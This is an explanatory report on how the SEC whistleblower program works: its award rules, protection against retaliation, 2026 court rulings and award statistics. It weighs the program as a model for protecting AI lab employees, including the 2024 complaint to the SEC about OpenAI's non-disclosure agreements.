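# The SEC Whistleblower Program as a Model for Protecting AI Lab Whistleblowers

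## How the SEC whistleblower program was designed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws that protect investors. Its whistleblower program pays people who report violations of those laws and gives them a right to sue an employer who punishes them for reporting. Congress created the program in July 2010 through section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. That section added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

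People who want to protect employees of AI companies have since drawn on the program. In a July 2024 letter to the SEC, anonymous whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's employment contracts violated its whistleblower rules, and in 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill for AI whistleblowers that borrows some of the program's provisions. The program is an imperfect model for AI companies because the SEC pays and protects people who report securities violations, while an AI employee may see a danger that breaks no law.

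### What Congress added in 2010

Congress wanted insiders to report violations to the government and was willing to pay them. According to the Senate report on the bill, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), people "with inside knowledge" could help the government prosecute violators and recover money for victims. The senators modeled the program on a 2006 program that pays people who report tax cheats to the Internal Revenue Service.

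Employees of public companies already had some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal. The act gave them a remedy if their employer punished them for reporting fraud, even if they had told only a supervisor. Buckley Sandler's *Supreme Court Limits Definition of Whistleblower* (2018) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the act was meant to disturb the "corporate code of silence". But Sarbanes-Oxley offered no reward, and an employee had to begin by filing a complaint with the Labor Department within 90 days, a limit that Dodd-Frank raised to 180. Dodd-Frank also added rewards and let whistleblowers sue directly in court, for the narrower purpose of getting information to the SEC.

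### From a tip to a payment

Section 21F, codified at § 78u–6 of the U.S. Code, defines a whistleblower as an individual, or several acting together, who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws in the manner the SEC prescribes. In practice, this means filing a form called a TCR, for "tip, complaint, or referral". Anyone who wants an award must file it within thirty days of first giving the SEC the information.

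To qualify for an award, a person must report voluntarily. They must come forward before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or securities regulator, or one of the industry's self-regulatory bodies contacts them about the subject. A report made in response to a request isn't voluntary, even if the request was informal and came without a subpoena. Someone who went unprompted to one of the other authorities can still receive an award if the SEC then contacts them first. A report also isn't voluntary if the person already had a legal duty to give the information to the SEC.

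The information also has to be original. It must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. It cannot come solely from a court hearing, a government report or the news, unless the whistleblower was the source. Because analysis counts, an outsider who works out a fraud from public filings can in principle qualify.

The information must also lead to a successful case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency denies claims when its enforcement staff never received the tip or did not use it. The case must end in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, which makes it a "covered action". Sanctions include penalties, interest and disgorgement (the surrender of illegal profits).

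Whistleblowers must apply to receive an award. When a case passes the threshold, the SEC posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 calendar days to do so, according to the SEC's program page. Staff make a preliminary determination, which the claimant can contest, and the commission issues a final order. A claimant who is denied an award has 30 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. Claimants cannot appeal the size of an award that falls within the legal range.

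Awards total 10% to 30% of the money collected, both in the SEC's own case and in related cases that certain other authorities bring based on the same information. If several whistleblowers succeed, they share that total. Once a person meets the conditions, the SEC must pay at least 10%.

The size of an award depends on how much money the SEC collects. Suppose the SEC wins $20 million from a company. If it collects all of it, the whistleblowers receive between $2 million and $6 million. If the company pays only $5 million before its money runs out, the range falls to between $500,000 and $1.5 million. If the company pays nothing, the whistleblowers get nothing, however good the tip was. The $1 million threshold depends instead on the sanctions ordered, so a case can pass it easily and still yield no award.

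The SEC's annual report describes an order of September 30, 2025, involving a whistleblower who had helped the agency's staff understand complicated transactions among numerous entities, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped with subpoenas. The SEC credited this help with saving its staff significant time, but made no payment because it had collected no money by the date of the order.

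### How the SEC sets the percentage

Four factors can raise an award within the range. The most important is usually the significance of the information. The SEC also considers how much the whistleblower helped during the investigation and any litigation, and how strong the law enforcement interest is, for instance because investors are still losing money or part of the scheme lies abroad. The fourth factor is whether the whistleblower used the company's own compliance or reporting system, though no one is required to report internally.

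The SEC can reduce an award for three reasons: unreasonable delay in reporting, the whistleblower's participation in or profit from the misconduct, and interference with the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal year 2025, it made reductions for delay in eight instances, for participation or profit in four, and for interference in none. Whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct can still receive an award, which makes sense because the program needs people close to a fraud, unless they are convicted of a crime related to the case.

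Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed an award of the full 30% when it does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million and none of the negative factors applies. It can still award less if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if a maximum award would run against the public interest or the aims of the program. The presumption covers collections of up to about $16.7 million, 30% of which is $5 million. A whistleblower in a $10 million case would start from $3 million. In the $20 million case above, the maximum award is $6 million, so the SEC would have to weigh the factors one by one. In these larger cases, it may not reduce the percentage on the grounds that the dollar amount is too high.

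The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which held about $318.5 million at the end of September 2025. The fund earns interest, and when its balance is $300 million or less, the SEC adds sanctions it has collected and does not distribute to victims. If the fund runs short, the SEC covers the difference from the sanctions it collected in the whistleblower's own case. Congress does not have to appropriate money for awards each year, and the SEC may not consider the fund's balance when it sets an award. This arrangement depends on the regulator regularly collecting large fines. An agency that received warnings about dangers but had no violators to fine would need another source of money.

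Congress excluded staff of the Justice Department, law enforcement bodies and financial regulators from receiving awards, along with certain auditors who learn of a violation while auditing a company's accounts. Anyone who knowingly lies to the SEC loses the award. The SEC can permanently ban a person who files three or more frivolous claims, and it banned five claimants in fiscal year 2025.

### Reporting anonymously

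A whistleblower can stay anonymous, even to the SEC, by reporting through a lawyer. The lawyer submits the information and later the claim for an award, but the whistleblower must reveal their identity before the SEC pays it.

If whistleblowers do give their name, the U.S. Code forbids the SEC and its staff to disclose anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal it. However, the SEC may have to give the information to a defendant once public proceedings begin. It may also share it with prosecutors and other regulators, who must generally keep it confidential, and with foreign authorities, who give whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate. Confidentiality is therefore strong during an investigation but weaker if the case goes to a contested hearing. It also doesn't prevent an employer from guessing who the whistleblower is, which may be possible in a small team where only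 a handful of people knew the reported fact.

### Two claimants who told someone else first

Two rulings in spring 2026 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, show that the conditions apply strictly even to people whose information clearly mattered.

The first claimant, known by the pseudonym John Doe, gave the news media information about misconduct at a large company. The SEC opened an investigation because of the news reports. Within days, a congressional committee asked him for an interview and documents, and he cooperated. Some months later the SEC contacted him, and he spoke to its staff. He filed the official form more than eleven months after that first contact. The investigation led to a successful case, and two other whistleblowers received $12 million from it, as Courthouse News reported from the oral argument. The SEC denied Doe's claim, saying he had not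 come forward voluntarily.

The D.C. Circuit rejected all three of Doe's arguments. He pointed out that Congress, in defining original information, expressly allowed for a whistleblower who is the source of a news story. The judges reasoned that originality concerns where information comes from, while voluntariness concerns how it reaches the SEC. Doe also noted that the tax program on which Congress modeled this one pays people who went to the press first, but the tax statute has no voluntariness requirement. Finally, he argued that withholding money from people who talk to journalists discourages speech that the First Amendment protects. But Doe lost because he had not told the SEC in time, and nothing had stopped him from telling the SEC and the press on the same day.

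The court did side with Doe on his request for a waiver. The SEC can waive its requirements in the public interest, and Doe had cited cases from 2014 and 2019 in which it had done so. The SEC rejected his request in a footnote that restated the program's general purpose and ignored those cases. The court found this reasoning inadequate even under a very deferential standard. It threw out the refusal and sent the request back to the SEC for a proper answer, so Doe may still be paid.

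The ruling does not fully settle what "voluntarily" means. Doe's most natural argument was that a person acts voluntarily if they act of their own free will, whether or not somebody asked first. The judges declined to consider it because he had not raised it before the SEC. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* called this perhaps the most interesting point in the case. Doe replies that he could not have known to raise the argument. He filed his objections in December 2021, and the Supreme Court did not tell judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes until *Loper Bright* in 2024.

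The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2026. In his *Application Directed to the Honorable John G. Roberts, Jr* (2026), Doe asked for more time to seek Supreme Court review on whether *Loper Bright* applies to cases already pending. The Chief Justice gave him until November 20, 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Doe had not yet filed the petition when he received the extension on September 3.

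Like Doe, the man in Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* tipped off a journalist first and lost. He told the journalist about possible foreign bribery and took the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. The lesson for an employee whose instinct is to warn the public is to file with the SEC first, or at least on the same day.

The other claimant of spring 2026 filed an internal complaint about her employer, according to the D.C. Circuit's short unpublished judgment of May 8 in *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The company passed the allegations on to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty. She submitted her own account to the SEC only after that.

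Under SEC rules, a person who reports to a company's compliance officials must give the SEC the same information within 120 days. The claimant missed that deadline by a wide margin. The SEC refused to waive it, and this time the court upheld the refusal, because in every earlier case she cited, the whistleblower had contacted the SEC before it acted. The program can therefore pay more to someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC, but it pays nothing to someone who reports only internally, even if her complaint led to the case.

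### Protection against retaliation

An award is uncertain, and an employee who is thinking of speaking up may care more about keeping a salary. Section 21F forbids an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower because of a lawful report. The employee can sue in federal district court without going to any agency first. If she wins, the court must order the employer to take her back with the seniority she would have had, pay her double the wages she lost, with interest, and cover her legal costs. Somebody who lost $400,000 in wages would receive $800,000 plus interest. (A separate SEC rule, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede reports to the agency, including by contract.)

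For some years it was unclear who could use these remedies. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* describes how Digital Realty Trust, a property company, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Labor Department, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

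Somers's position had support from a 2011 SEC rule that extended protection from retaliation to employees who reported only to their employer, according to Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018). The appeals court also agreed with him. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) summarizes the court's view that a person had to inform the SEC to earn a reward, but not to be protected from retaliation.

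The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on February 21, 2018. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion held that Somers was not a whistleblower because Congress had defined the term as someone who provides information to the SEC, and he had provided none before his dismissal. Courthouse News quotes her concession that this reading "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals" than the one Somers and the government wanted, but she did not accept that it made the protection meaningless. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* notes that about 80% of the people who received awards in 2016 had reported internally before they went to the SEC. Because the SEC keeps identities secret, an employer will often know only about the internal complaint and retaliate for that, and an employee who has also told the SEC can then sue.

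The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only people who won awards, all of whom had by definition gone to the SEC. It does not measure how many employees complain to a manager, lose their jobs and never contact a regulator, and the ruling leaves those employees out. It also leaves out an employee whose company fires her the day after she speaks to her boss, even if she writes to the SEC the following week.

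As Davis Polk pointed out after the decision, people in that position can still seek protection under Sarbanes-Oxley if they work for a company it covers and act quickly.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Dodd-Frank (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Mainly employees of public companies | Employees who have given the SEC information about a securities violation |
| Is an internal report enough? | Yes | No |
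| First step | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Time limit | 180 days (90 before Dodd-Frank) | Six years from the retaliation, or three from learning the key facts; never more than ten |
| Back pay | Single, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Reward for the information | None | 10% to 30% of sanctions collected, in cases above $1 million |

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to any "employer", including private companies, so it protects a private firm's employee who has reported a securities violation to the SEC. An employee of a private firm who has told only a manager usually has no protection under either law.

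## What the program has achieved since 2011

The SEC began taking tips under the program in August 2011. In fiscal 2012, its first full year (federal fiscal years end on September 30), it received 3,001 tips and made its first award, of about $50,000. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Awards in the two years since have raised the total to more than $2.4 billion.

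The amount awarded varies widely from year to year. It peaked at about $600 million in fiscal 2023 (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*) and fell to a tenth of that two years later. In fiscal 2026, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to the final figures it published on November 16 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). In the table, the tip counts for 2022 and 2023 come from Arnold & Porter (2024), and the awards for 2022 come from Cointelegraph's *SEC issues record whistleblower award of $279M*.

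| Fiscal year | Tips | Awarded | Number of awards | Least that authorities collected in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,001 | $50,000 | 1 | $0.2 million |
| 2022 | 12,322 | $229 million | 103 | $760 million |
| 2023 | 18,354 | $600 million | 68 | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 24,980 | $255 million | 47 | $850 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $200 million |
| 2026 | – | $158 million | 65 | $530 million |

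The last column divides the awards by 0.3, because an award cannot exceed 30% of the money collected. The result is the least that the SEC and other authorities can have collected, often in earlier years. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) used the same method to estimate that between $855 million and $2.55 billion was collected in the cases that led to the 2024 awards. For all awards up to September 2024, the minimum is about $7.3 billion. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a lower figure, more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023, but the awards made by then imply a minimum of about $6.5 billion.

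The SEC would have collected some of this money without any tip. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 contributed to one that was already open. About 62% of the 47 were insiders, and the rest were outsiders such as investors and competitors.

### What the totals hide

Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields, a law firm, subtracted their tips from the totals and found that everyone else sent about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, so the record total in 2024 was due to those two people. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves about 15,000 tips, roughly a third more than in 2024, although awards fell sharply in 2025.

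Most tips have little to do with what an employee of an AI company might report. In fiscal 2025, more than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent securities offerings. Only 11% concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category closest to a complaint that a company has misled investors about its technology.

A few large awards also make up much of the money. One person's $279 million was nearly half of the total for 2023. In 2024, two people shared $98 million, of which one received $82 million. By August 10, 2026, the SEC had awarded $88 million in fiscal 2026, and nearly 90% of it went to three people, who received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. The $50 million award went to someone who gave the SEC information early in an investigation of a company that misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards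 Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

Most of the others received far less. By August, fourteen people had been awarded under $500,000 and only six more than $1 million. The average award was about $3.3 million ($88 million over 27 awards), which is well above the $1.25 million of 2025 and not a historic low, contrary to the title of Wang's article. The median was low, at less than $500,000. The median is a better guide to what an employee might earn from a report, and for a well-paid engineer it may not cover the loss of a career.

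### The fall of 2025 and the partial recovery

The award total for fiscal 2025 was the lowest since 2017. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the next three months, as Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported. This was only the second fiscal year since 2016 to begin with a quarter without awards.

Denials had been high for some time, and in fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, more than five times the number it rewarded. In its annual report, the agency presents this as efficiency. It issued 198 preliminary decisions through a shortened procedure for claims that are relatively easy to reject, and it argues that frivolous claims slow down the good ones. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, also defended the denials, saying the agency was clearing a backlog. In Phillips & Cohen's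 *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he found "reason for cautious optimism".

Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, disagrees. He told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" defeat the program's purpose, because only large sums persuade senior executives to come forward. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026) adds that the agency barely promoted its 2025 results. Both critics have money at stake, since Kohn represents whistleblowers and Constantine Cannon is a law firm with a whistleblower practice. McKessy now works for such a firm too. That gives his defense of the SEC more weight, though these firms also have reason to keep potential clients hopeful.

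The final figures for 2026 support part of each account. The year's total was more than double the 2025 total but well below the 2024 total. Between August 10 and September 30 the SEC awarded about $70 million more through around 40 further awards, more than it had made in the preceding ten months. Its staff had recommended awards in 82 preliminary decisions during fiscal 2025, so some of the missing awards were probably only delayed. Smoak, who writes for the same law firm, now called Constantine LLP, still considers the SEC stingier than before but sees continued strong support for the program.

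The fall in enforcement is a more lasting threat. The SEC brought 22% fewer cases in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 cases and orders to pay about $1.1 billion. Actions against public companies fell by 71%, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). Outten & Golden, another firm that represents whistleblowers, says the agency has also cut its staff by 17%, merged field offices and disbanded enforcement units.

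SEC chairman Paul Atkins describes the change as deliberate. Orrick (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency had "put a stop to regulation by enforcement" and had returned to fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust. SEC leaders also say that they do not measure success by the number of cases or dollars. That is reasonable for enforcement in general, since a regulator can inflate both numbers with easy cases, but whistleblowers are paid out of those dollars. Even if the SEC collected the whole $1.1 billion and all of it came from whistleblowers' cases, awards at the maximum 30% would total $330 million, a little over half of what it awarded in 2023.

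The SEC pays awards after a case ends, often years later, so the enforcement decline under Atkins can explain little of the 2025 drop in awards. That decline will affect awards in later years.

### Whether rewards reduce fraud

The money collected is a poor measure of how much fraud the program prevents, because a program that deterred every fraud would collect nothing. Three studies address prevention more directly, though two of them concern an older law.

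The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traces who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries.

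This large gap fits the idea that rewards bring insiders forward, but health care also differs from other industries in other ways. Its employees may see fraud more easily, for instance in billing records. The sample also includes only discovered frauds, so it cannot show whether rewards deter fraud.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, found that stronger financial incentives led to more False Claims Act suits and longer government investigations, and raised both the share of suits the government joined and the share that settled. If money had mainly attracted weak cases, those shares should have fallen. However, the study measures how much alleged misconduct comes to light, and a settlement does not prove that a company broke the law. A person who sues under the False Claims Act also has more control over the case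 than someone who sends a tip to the SEC.

Only Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested the SEC program's effect on fraud directly, in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Dodd-Frank covered all public companies at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared companies by whether state versions of the False Claims Act had already exposed them to whistleblower suits because state pension funds owned their shares. If the SEC program deters fraud, it should have changed behavior most at companies that had not been exposed before. Berger and Lee found that the likelihood of accounting fraud at these companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to the others.

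The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, even though companies were recovering from a financial crisis and adapting to the rest of Dodd-Frank in those years. Researchers can also observe only fraud that someone detects or that leaves traces in a company's accounts. And because Congress introduced the awards, the confidentiality rules and the right to sue together, the study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the protections. It therefore does not show how much deterrence would remain under a law that copied the protections but left out the awards, as the 2025 AI bill does.

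### Lessons from thirty cases for an AI office

To learn what would lead AI whistleblowers to come forward, Beri and Baker studied 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. One list was from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing (23%), followed by safety violations (20%). The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case and recorded 58 facts from interviews and press coverage. Where they could not establish a fact for every case, they give a range.

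At least 26 of the 30 people had moral reasons for speaking up, and only eight had financial ones. This is weak evidence against rewards, because only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The researchers therefore rest their argument for rewards mainly on other work, including a 2023 review of experiments which found that payment makes people more likely to report. The review found conflicting evidence on whether money crowds out moral motives. An earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers is mildly reassuring on this point, because they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though all of them stood to gain financially.

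For AI, Beri and Baker suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of fines than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the fines are very large. Someone who leaves a leading AI company may give up an exceptional salary and, because the industry is close-knit, may also lose friends. But the office Beri and Baker propose would uncover violations of AI regulations, so it would not reward warnings about dangers that no rule covers.

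Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs as a result, and at least four people received death threats. Only four had sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker doubt that seeking anonymity is this rare among whistleblowers in general, since people who stay anonymous seldom become famous enough for such lists. They recommend anonymous reporting anyway, because it makes retaliation harder.

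They also found that half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their own organization, while at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, people who follow this path start out unprotected.

Beri and Baker base their advice on staffing on the work of the legal scholar Alexander Platt, not on the 30 cases. They cite him for the view that a team of 30 to 50 people cannot properly sift tens of thousands of tips a year. The SEC's whistleblower office had about 30 people in September 2024, including 18 staff attorneys and four contractors. But much of its work is judging award claims, and other enforcement staff help sort and investigate tips, so the size of the office alone is weak evidence of how well the SEC handles tips.

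Thirty such cases can prove very little about causes, and the researchers acknowledge the main reasons. Every whistleblower in the sample eventually succeeded. To learn what makes people speak up, the study would have to compare them with similar people who stayed silent, but it has only scattered information about colleagues who stayed silent. The sample is also small, so even if it were a perfect random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share with a financial motive could plausibly lie anywhere between about 14% and 44%. The cases are better suited to showing what whistleblowers go through, which is enough to support several of the recommendations, such as an advice service for people under severe stress.

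### Weak tips and specialist lawyers

Critics of rewards say that the chance of a large payment attracts people with little to report. The two prolific senders of tips are the obvious example, although nobody has shown that money was their motive. The SEC has limited ways to stop them, because its ban for frivolous claims does not apply to someone who sends thousands of poor tips but never claims an award.

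Defenders reply that a poor tip earns its sender nothing. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because companies regularly fined over false reports would have less reason to obey the law. Dey and her colleagues found that the government joined a larger share of suits when incentives were stronger, which also counts against the fear that they would attract too many worthless claims. Neither point addresses the objection about staff time, since a good tip may still wait while officials read bad ones. That delay could matter more for a warning about an AI system due for release next week than for a fraud case that takes years.

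A tip that earns no award can still be useful, for example by helping in a case too small to qualify for one. In 2024, the SEC received 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, but many of those people had submitted their tips in earlier years, so these figures don't show what share of tips lead to awards.

The second complaint is about the lawyers. Firms that represent whistleblowers usually take a share of the award, and anonymous claimants must hire a lawyer. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), Platt argued that the SEC has in effect handed much of the sorting of tips to private lawyers, who answer to no one for how they do it. The firms and the regulators also have close ties. Phillips & Cohen, for example, employs the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and a former director of the equivalent office at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives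 markets. The firm advertises that its clients have received 26 awards under the two programs.

Such firms also write much of the public commentary on the program. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Whistleblower 2024 Report Details Continued Success of Program* (2024) calls the program a "crown jewel" of the agency, but the firm makes its money from awards. Berger and Lee's work is better evidence, though the firm's praise may be deserved.

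A law firm that is paid only when its client wins has good reason to turn away weak cases and prepare strong ones well, which saves the SEC work. The same incentive leads it to choose cases by the size of the likely fine. An AI company employee whose serious safety concern has no prospect of leading to a fine would have to pay for a lawyer or find one willing to work for free.

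## The 2024 complaint against OpenAI and the reach of securities law

In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, so they did not have to show that its technology was dangerous or that any investor had lost money.

### Vested equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn in stages. Once equity has "vested", it is normally theirs to keep. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids revealing specified information, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticizing the company, even based on public facts. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated the NDA. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose vested equity "likely worth millions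 of dollars", according to the Vox story quoted in Willison (2024).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he added that he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in the company's documents. On May 23, OpenAI released most former employees from the clauses and promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Even if OpenAI never used the provision, an employee with most of her savings in its equity had to take the threat seriously.

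On June 4, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and leave their vested equity alone;
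- set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization;
- let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers turned to the companies because they thought the law would not help them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated".

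### When a contract breaks the rule by itself

Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, forbids "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company breaks the rule by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. The SEC also counts the agreement itself as such an action, so it can punish a company for what employees signed without finding anyone who stayed silent because of it.

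The SEC announced its first case of this kind in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering firm in Houston. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no instance in which KBR had kept someone from contacting it. KBR still paid $130,000 and amended the statement to make clear that staff could report possible violations to federal agencies without permission.

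The largest penalty, $18 million, was for agreements with customers. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), J.P. Morgan Securities regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency on their own initiative.

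OpenAI was a private company in 2024, but the rule applies to private companies too. In September 2023, the SEC settled with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, for $225,000. Monolith's separation agreements had required some departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC reasoned that a company impedes reports if it takes away the money Congress offered for them.

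### The letter of July 1, 2024

The lawyer Stephen Kohn, who also criticized the SEC's recent award denials, filed the complaint against OpenAI in June 2024. On July 1 he sent a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. He wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so there may have been only one (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from Senator Grassley's office and reported on it on July 13.

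Kohn's firm, KKC, listed four alleged violations in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). In the letter, Kohn supported each allegation with earlier SEC cases.

| Alleged term in OpenAI's agreements | How it could impede a report | Earlier cases cited |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause with no exemption for reports to the SEC | A report of wrongdoing is also criticism | Brink's (2022) |
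| Company consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The employee has to tell the employer first | KBR (2015), BlueLinx (2016), Guggenheim Securities (2021), Brink's (2022) |
| Secrecy about agreements that themselves break the rule | The SEC may never see the unlawful terms | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee loses a reason to take the risk | BlueLinx and Health Net (2016), BlackRock and HomeStreet (2017), Gaia (2023) |

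The consent requirement would probably do the most damage, because an employee who asks for permission gives up the anonymity the SEC offers. Kohn's firm has kept the complaint and its exhibits confidential, so outsiders cannot check the exact wording of the terms he objected to.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a nondisclosure clause. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all current and past employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC anonymously. They asked for a fine for each improper agreement and an order requiring OpenAI to undo the "chilling effect" of its old agreements.

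OpenAI had begun to change its exit documents before the complaint, but Kohn argued that it should still pay a penalty. The KBR case supports him, because the SEC penalized KBR even though the company wrote its confidentiality statement before Dodd-Frank existed and agreed to correct it and notify past signers.

### The response

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. She added that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She didn't address the complaint's allegations that older agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to regulators and to waive whistleblower awards.

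Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint. The agency would not confirm that it had received one, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. That does not mean the SEC found the contracts lawful, since it investigates in private and can drop an inquiry without announcing it.

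Members of Congress also pressed the company. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman about the lifelong clauses. In a letter of August 1, Senator Grassley (2024) gave Altman two weeks to say whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The second question was the most useful, because records of such requests would show whether staff believed they needed consent.

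The Post's story opened with the grave risks that AI may pose to humanity. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) says the complaint also asked the SEC to look beyond the contracts and investigate any misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". But all four violations Kohn listed were contract terms that would be just as unlawful at a company outside the AI industry.

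Rule 21F-17 therefore gives AI employees much less than the June open letter asked for. OpenAI could comply by exempting reports to the SEC from its agreements and dropping the award waiver, while still forbidding former staff to criticize it in public. The exemption would not protect an engineer who wanted to tell a journalist that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Enforcement since the complaint

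The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the general effect of NDAs on whistleblowers in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026). GAO interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists at six organizations that deal with whistleblowing. Most of the specialists said that a broad NDA can deter employees even if no court would enforce it, because employees may not know it is unenforceable and may have to pay a lawyer to find out.

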